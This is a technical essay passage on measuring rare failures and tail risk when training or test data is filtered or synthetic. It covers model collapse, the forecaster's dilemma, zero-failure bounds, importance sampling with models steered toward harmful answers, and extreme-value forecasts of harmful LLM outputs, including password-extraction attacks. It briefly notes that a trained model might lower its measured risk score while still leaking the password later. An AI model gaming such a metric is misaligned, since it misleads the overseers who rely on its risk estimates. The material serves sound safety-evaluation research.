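### Model collapse

Generated data can also remove the rare cases it was meant to add. If one model trains on real data and a second trains only on the first model's output, the second can learn only the rare cases that the first happened to generate. Repeating this can gradually eliminate rare cases, which is one form of model collapse.

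Suppose a file of 10,000 driving scenes contains a few examples of one type of crash. A generator learns their frequency perfectly and produces 10,000 new scenes, which become the only training data for the next generator, and so on. Chance alone can then remove the crash:

| Examples in the original file | Chance that the type has vanished after 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
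| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 10 | Less than 0.01% | 4% | 18% |

Once the number of crash examples reaches zero, it stays there, because later generators have none to learn from. The *expected* number never changes, because some chains lose the crash while others end up with too many examples of it. An average over many chains would therefore hide the loss.

Real generators also make systematic errors, which compound when each generator trains on the previous one's output. If each one produces 20% too few crashes, only about 11% of the original share remains after ten rounds (0.8¹⁰). An emulator that makes every heatwave slightly too mild would cause the same kind of drift if the next emulator trained on its output. Screening generated scenes for resemblance to the existing data can speed up the drift, because it rejects new extremes first. Screening them against physical limits is safer.

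The main protection is to keep the original records in every round. If each new training set contains the 10,000 real scenes as well as 10,000 generated ones, the real crashes can't disappear, although their share may halve. The team also needs to label generated scenes as such, or it eventually won't know which scenes are real.

In his talk abstract, Hassanzadeh proposes a cycle in which an AI model guides the search for extremes, retrains on what the search finds, and guides the next search. This cycle is less prone to collapse because a physics-based model simulates the storms in every round. But if the AI model begins to rank one kind of storm too low, the search will find fewer storms of that kind, and the next model will have fewer to learn from. Reserving some runs for random sampling would give those storms a chance to reappear.

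## Measuring tail risk after filtering

A team that has deleted, capped or added records still has to find out how this affected the tail. The usual test score is little help. For example, the weather models trained without strong cyclones matched the others on average error.

### Three training sets and an untouched test

The team should set some extremes aside before it runs the filter, and use them only for testing. It should hold out whole events, such as a storm or every clip of one crash, because training on one hour of a storm makes the next hour unfairly easy to predict. It should also decide beforehand what counts as extreme, and keep ordinary cases in the test too.

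Then it trains three versions of the model that differ only in their data. The full version gets all the remaining records, the filtered version gets those that pass the filter, and the random version loses as many records as the filter removed, chosen at random. The gap between the full and random versions measures the effect of having less data, and the gap between the random and filtered versions measures the effect of losing the specific records the filter removed. Sun and colleagues used a random control for storms, but theirs kept every storm. A better control for judging an ordinary filter deletes extremes at the same rate as other records.

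Each version needs several training runs, as in the cyclone experiment. Here are invented results for five runs of each:

| Training data | Average error | Extremes missed, out of 100 | False alarms per 1,000 ordinary cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 2.00 | 9, 11, 12, 8, 10 | 5 |
| Random | 2.05 | 12, 10, 13, 11, 9 | 5 |
| Filtered | 1.97 | 31, 24, 38, 27, 30 | 3 |

Filtering appears to improve average error slightly, but every filtered run missed far more extremes than the runs trained on the full data or on randomly reduced data. The results for those two groups overlap, so removing data at random did little or no harm.

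The filter may still be worth using. If one case in 10,000 is extreme, a million cases include 100 extremes. The filtered model misses about 19 more of them than the random one but raises about 2,000 fewer false alarms, so it is better if a missed extreme is less than about 105 times as bad as a false alarm. The team needs both columns to make that comparison.

### When the test data went through the same filter

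Many teams clean their data before splitting it into training and test sets, so the filter also removes the test cases that would have exposed the damage. This lowered the delivery robot's measured CVaR to 1, even though the robot kept hitting people.

It can even reverse the result of a comparison. Suppose a test has 100,000 cases, including 100 extremes. Training on filtered data raises the failure rate on extremes from 5% to 60% but lowers it on ordinary cases from 0.1% to 0.08%. The filter would delete 90 of the 100 extremes:

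| Test set | Failures, model trained on full data | Failures, model trained on filtered data |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 105 | 140 |
| Filtered | 100 | 86 |

On the untouched test, filtering increases failures by a third. On the filtered test, it appears to reduce them by 14%.

A team can inherit this problem by downloading a dataset that has already been filtered. WildChat is a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) reports that its July 2024 version had 1,039,785 conversations, including toxic ones. The current public release has 837,989 and leaves out the toxic ones, which are available only by request in a restricted version. There are good reasons to restrict such material, but a safety test on the public release covers only the milder conversations.

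### Judging forecasts only by disasters

Testing only on extremes has the opposite fault, because a car that brakes constantly would do very well on a test made up only of imminent crashes.

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, demonstrate this with a simulation. Each outcome is the sum of a part that a good forecaster can know, with a variance of 1/3, and pure noise, with a variance of 2/3. They compare three forecasts over 10,000 cases:

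| Forecast | Mean squared error, all cases | Mean squared error, largest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| The knowable part (the best possible forecast) | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always the long-run average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| The knowable part plus 2.5 | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The absurdly exaggerated forecast in the last row scores best on the extreme cases. An outcome of 2 is usually partly luck, and on average only 0.67 of it could have been predicted. The best forecast is therefore about 1.33 too low in such cases, while the exaggerated one is about 1.17 too high.

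Evaluators can avoid this problem if they don't choose cases by how they turned out. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping cases by forecast and comparing each group's forecast with its average outcome. If a model gave a 30% chance of a flood on each of 200 days, about 60 of those days should have had one. Evaluators can also choose cases by something known in advance, such as a storm's state when the forecast began or the wording of a dangerous request.

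For forecasts that give probabilities, Lerch and colleagues favour scores that cover every case but put more weight on the extreme range. One of these, the threshold-weighted CRPS, is

score = the integral, over all values z above a threshold t, of [F(z) − 1(y ≤ z)]²

where F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most z, and 1(y ≤ z) is 1 if the real outcome y was at most z and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. A forecast that exaggerates the danger pays for it on every ordinary day, when y stays below t but F leaves too much probability above it. Lerch and colleagues find no obvious equivalent for forecasts that give a single number.

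Studying record heat, Wessel and colleagues fixed their thresholds in advance and applied this score to all cases. They also divided the number of extremes that occurred by the number the forecasts implied. For records forecast three days ahead, ECMWF's raw ensemble had a ratio of 1.48, so it predicted too few. Computing the same ratio would quickly identify a model whose training data had lost its extremes.

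### What a clean test can prove

With an honest test in place, the next problem is size. If a system fails with probability p, it gets through n independent tests without failing with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that the clean result leaves reasonably possible:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a million tests produce no failures, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3 per million. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of uses to get the expected number of failures. At the upper bound, ten billion uses would produce about 30,000 failures, though the true number may be zero.

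Most safety tests are far smaller. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a model that responds harmfully to one prompt in 1,000. That model would have a 73% chance of giving no harmful responses on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests. Reducing that chance below 5% takes more than 2,995 prompts, but the largest of the eight test sets reviewed has 2,100. Small tests can still support modest claims. By the formula in *CORE-RL* (2026), about 45 episodes without a failure are enough to show with 90% confidence that a robot fails less than 5% of the time.

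The rule assumes that every test has the same chance of failure. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) points out that one may instead assume that developers have already tuned the system to pass. A team does something similar when it tries ten filters and reports the one whose model had no test failures, so it needs fresh cases for the final check.

Language models add another complication, because the same prompt can produce different answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put the StrongREJECT requests to five models, first taking one answer per request and then 10,000:

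| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The chance of a harmful answer also depended on the prompt's wording. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Qwen's estimated chance of a harmful answer was 1 in 5,000, but an innocent paraphrase raised it to 45%. The phrasing of a few hundred test prompts could therefore make a filter look harmless or harmful.

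### Kinds of failure that nobody has seen

A count of failures also leaves out how varied they are. Developers can often fix a kind of failure once they know about it, so the greater worry may be the kinds that testing has missed. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next run will show a new kind of failure by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of runs. If 12 kinds appeared exactly once in 10,000 runs, the estimate is 0.12%.

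That works for a test of fixed length. But developers usually check results as they come in and stop when these seem good enough, which gives them many chances to stop on a lucky result. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) provides an upper bound that holds no matter when testing stops.

The method works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the chance of a new kind of failure is below 1%. In the simplest version, each run without a new kind of failure multiplies the money by 1.01, and a run with one leaves 1% of it. If the chance is 1% or more, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the money has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. After 302 runs in a row with nothing new, it passes 20, and the developer can reject a rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. The full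 method averages over many bet sizes and starting times, so that one early discovery doesn't lose nearly all the money. On records of real coding agents, it gave tighter bounds than a Good–Turing bound corrected for repeated checking.

The basic guarantee covers tasks like those in the test. Li and colleagues extend it to tests drawn from a different mix of tasks, but it still doesn't cover kinds of tasks that the test can never contain.

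### Why CVaR estimates jump around

CVaR has the same weakness as a count, because the few cases in the tail decide it. The delivery robot's true CVaR for the worst 1% was 100.9, with one collision per 1,000 runs. A team that tests it on 1,000 runs averages the worst ten:

| Collisions in the test | Chance | Estimated CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 1 |
| 1 | 37% | 100.9 |
| 2 | 18% | 200.8 |
| 3 or more | 8% | 300.7 or more |

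Two teams could test the same robot and report figures 200 times apart. With 100,000 runs the typical error falls to about 10%.

Severity can also vary. If one collision in a test of 10,000 runs has a severity of 100,000 instead of 1,000, that alone raises the CVaR by about 1,000. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the test results, fails when the sample contains no collisions, because every resample will give a CVaR of exactly 1. A team that reports CVaR should therefore also report how many severe cases the estimate is based on.

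### Making rare failures common

Importance sampling gets more information from the same number of tests. Feng and colleagues used it to convert crash rates in hostile simulated traffic into realistic ones, and the arithmetic is the same for language models:

probability of failure = the average, over samples from q, of [p(x)/q(x)] × (1 if x is a failure, 0 if not)

Here p(x) is the probability of x in normal use and q(x) is its probability under a substitute chosen to fail more often.

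Angell and colleagues make the substitute by steering the model's internal activity towards harmful answers. Suppose a model answers a request harmfully once in 10,000 tries. An ordinary sample of 500 answers has a 95% chance of containing no harmful ones. If the steered version answers harmfully half the time, 500 answers will include about 250 harmful ones. On average, the original model was 1/5,000 as likely as the steered version to write each of these, so the estimated rate is 250 × (1/5,000) / 500, or 1 in 10,000.

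In practice the weights vary, and a few large ones can dominate the result. Angell and colleagues therefore mix the steered model with the original, or switch back to the original partway through an answer, and search for the settings that give the steadiest estimates. Their estimates agreed with those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method needs access to the model's parameters, a reliable automatic judge of harm, and a substitute model that can produce every harmful answer the original can.

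*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) applies the idea to prompts instead of answers. Wu and Hilton estimated how often a random prompt would make a given token the top choice of very small language models. They ran about 4.3 billion prompts to find the true probabilities, which were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

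Two of their methods use importance sampling and change the prompts to make the target token more likely. Another, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, splits the model's final internal activity into two parts, treats them as independent, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, without the need to find a prompt that produces the target token. Importance sampling was more accurate than Quadratic Logit Decomposition, and all of these methods were more accurate than ordinary sampling. However, the test was simple, since it used prompts made of independently chosen tokens and only one token of output.

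Parulekar and Liu (2026) rate importance sampling less highly in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. On the same task, it often found no prompt that produced the rarest tokens, so it estimated their probability as zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such zeros with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice.

Parulekar and Liu use multilevel splitting instead. It breaks a rare event into stages, keeps the samples that come closest to the event at each stage, and makes varied copies of them to start the next. If a tenth of the samples survive each of nine stages, the estimate is 0.1⁹, or 1 in a billion. Multilevel splitting was usually the most accurate method when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, Quadratic Logit Decomposition did better because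 it tends to overestimate. A team looking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer a method that overestimates.

### Extending a line beyond the data

Importance sampling produces many failures on purpose, and Schwarzer and Niekum warn that this may be dangerous if the failures are severe. Extrapolation avoids it by measuring how close a system comes to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, do this in five steps:

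1. For each of m test prompts, estimate the probability p that the model's answer is harmful.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Rank the scores and treat the ith highest as having a rarity of i/(m + 1).
4. Fit a straight line, ln(rarity) = aψ + b, to the ten highest scores.
5. Extend the line to a rarity of 1/n, where n is the number of prompts expected in use, and convert the score back to a probability.

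The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the mathematics of maxima. The tails of many distributions approach one of three standard shapes, and for one of them, the Gumbel, the logarithm of rarity is roughly linear in the score.

Suppose that among 1,000 test prompts, one in 100 has a p of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, and on a straight line it keeps shrinking by a third with every tenfold increase in prompts:

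| Prompts | Harm probability of the riskiest prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 464 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 60 |

Jones and colleagues forecast this worst-prompt risk, along with the share of prompts above a chosen risk level and the chance that at least one answer in a deployment is harmful. This chance can be high even if no prompt is very risky. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

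They tested the forecasts on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts of the highest risk among 90,000 prompts, made from 900 prompts, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. The forecasts were also accurate in a smaller test that used sampled answers.

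The method has clear limits. Each forecast depends on only ten scores, the tests extended at most a thousandfold beyond the data, and the test prompts came from the same source as those in the simulated deployment.

### Where the forecasts fall short

Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on eleven models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, using real prompts that WildChat marks as toxic. They measured risk as the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. With 44 test prompts, the forecast was too low for all eleven models at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst size, the true risk was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. This ratio showed no consistent trend with model size.

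They divide the error into parts:

forecast − actual highest score = rank term + curvature term − occupancy term + a remainder

The rank term is random error. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,001 event, but its true probability may be one in 300 or one in 5,000. This error has the same distribution for every model, apart from its scale, and with ten scores it makes forecasts slightly too high on average.

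The curvature term appears when the tail isn't straight. The forecast is too low if scores rise faster and faster among rarer prompts, because the line falls below them, and too high if scores level off. With larger test sets of 5,000 prompts, average forecasts were too high for four of the five scores that Schwarzer and Niekum examined, apparently because some of those scores have an upper limit.

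The occupancy term matters most for filtering. It arises when deployment contains a rare, risky kind of prompt that the test set happens to lack. In one of their experiments, a model must keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts are attacks optimised to extract it. A test set of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 prompts will usually contain at least one. When the test set contains none, the line describes the milder prompts accurately but doesn't reflect the risk from the attacks.

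No forecaster can recover information that the common prompts don't contain, so Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of tasks into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, use the test set to forecast the deployment, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error. A mask blocks adjustments that would reduce the error by raising a task's risk score. Without the mask, and with a fixed split, the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50% as the forecast improved.

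The table shows how many times smaller the squared forecast error became on new tasks. The gridworld is a simulated maze with rare traps:

| Training | Password game | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the forecast, leave the model alone | Under 6 | 6 |
| Train directly for lower risk or higher reward | Under 6 | 15 |
| Train for forecastability | About 60 | 14 |
| Train for forecastability and correct the forecast | About 75 | 52 |

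When squared error falls sixtyfold, the typical error becomes about eight times smaller. In the gridworld, forecastability training was no better than ordinary training until the researchers also corrected the forecasts.

The gain on real toxic prompts was only 3.2-fold, using a version of the training that changes the model as little as possible. An earlier attempt on these prompts had left the models answering most ordinary questions with strings of asterisks. The researchers also warn that a model might learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply. To test for this, they checked 8,064 longer replies from each 4-billion-parameter model. The original leaked the password in 388 and the trained one in none.

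### Forecasts from filtered test sets

None of these studies was designed to test what filtering does to an evaluation set, so I am inferring this from their results. An ordinary test set can miss a rare kind of case by chance, and a larger one may include it. But if a filter removes every case of that kind, no test set drawn from the filtered data will include one, however large it is.

Schwarzer and Niekum came close to testing this by drawing the password game's test prompts only from the mildest type of attack and its deployment prompts from the other types. The squared error of the original model's forecast rose from 3.08 to 13.83, so the typical error grew from about 1.8 to 3.7 orders of magnitude. Forecastability training worked about as well as before, but only because it trained on samples of the harsher prompts.

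Even a mild filter can make a forecast much too low. In the earlier example, a line through the ten riskiest of 1,000 prompts put the highest risk among 100,000 prompts at 1 in 60. Suppose that all ten scores lie exactly on the line, and a filter deletes those ten prompts, 1% of the total, before the test. A new line through the ten riskiest of the remaining 990 gives about 1 in 59,000, which is about a thousand times too low.

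Checking that the filtered set still resembles the original won't reveal whether tail risk has changed. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of scores can be almost identical by common measures of overall difference and still differ by any amount at the far end. In their construction, adding two high-risk inputs per million can raise the one-in-a-million score by any chosen amount, while the overall difference becomes negligible as the numbers grow.

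A filtered test set is right only when the finished product screens its inputs with the same filter, because the model then never receives what the filter blocks. The team still has to test the model on the extremes that get past the filter, which would be one in ten if it catches 90% of them.
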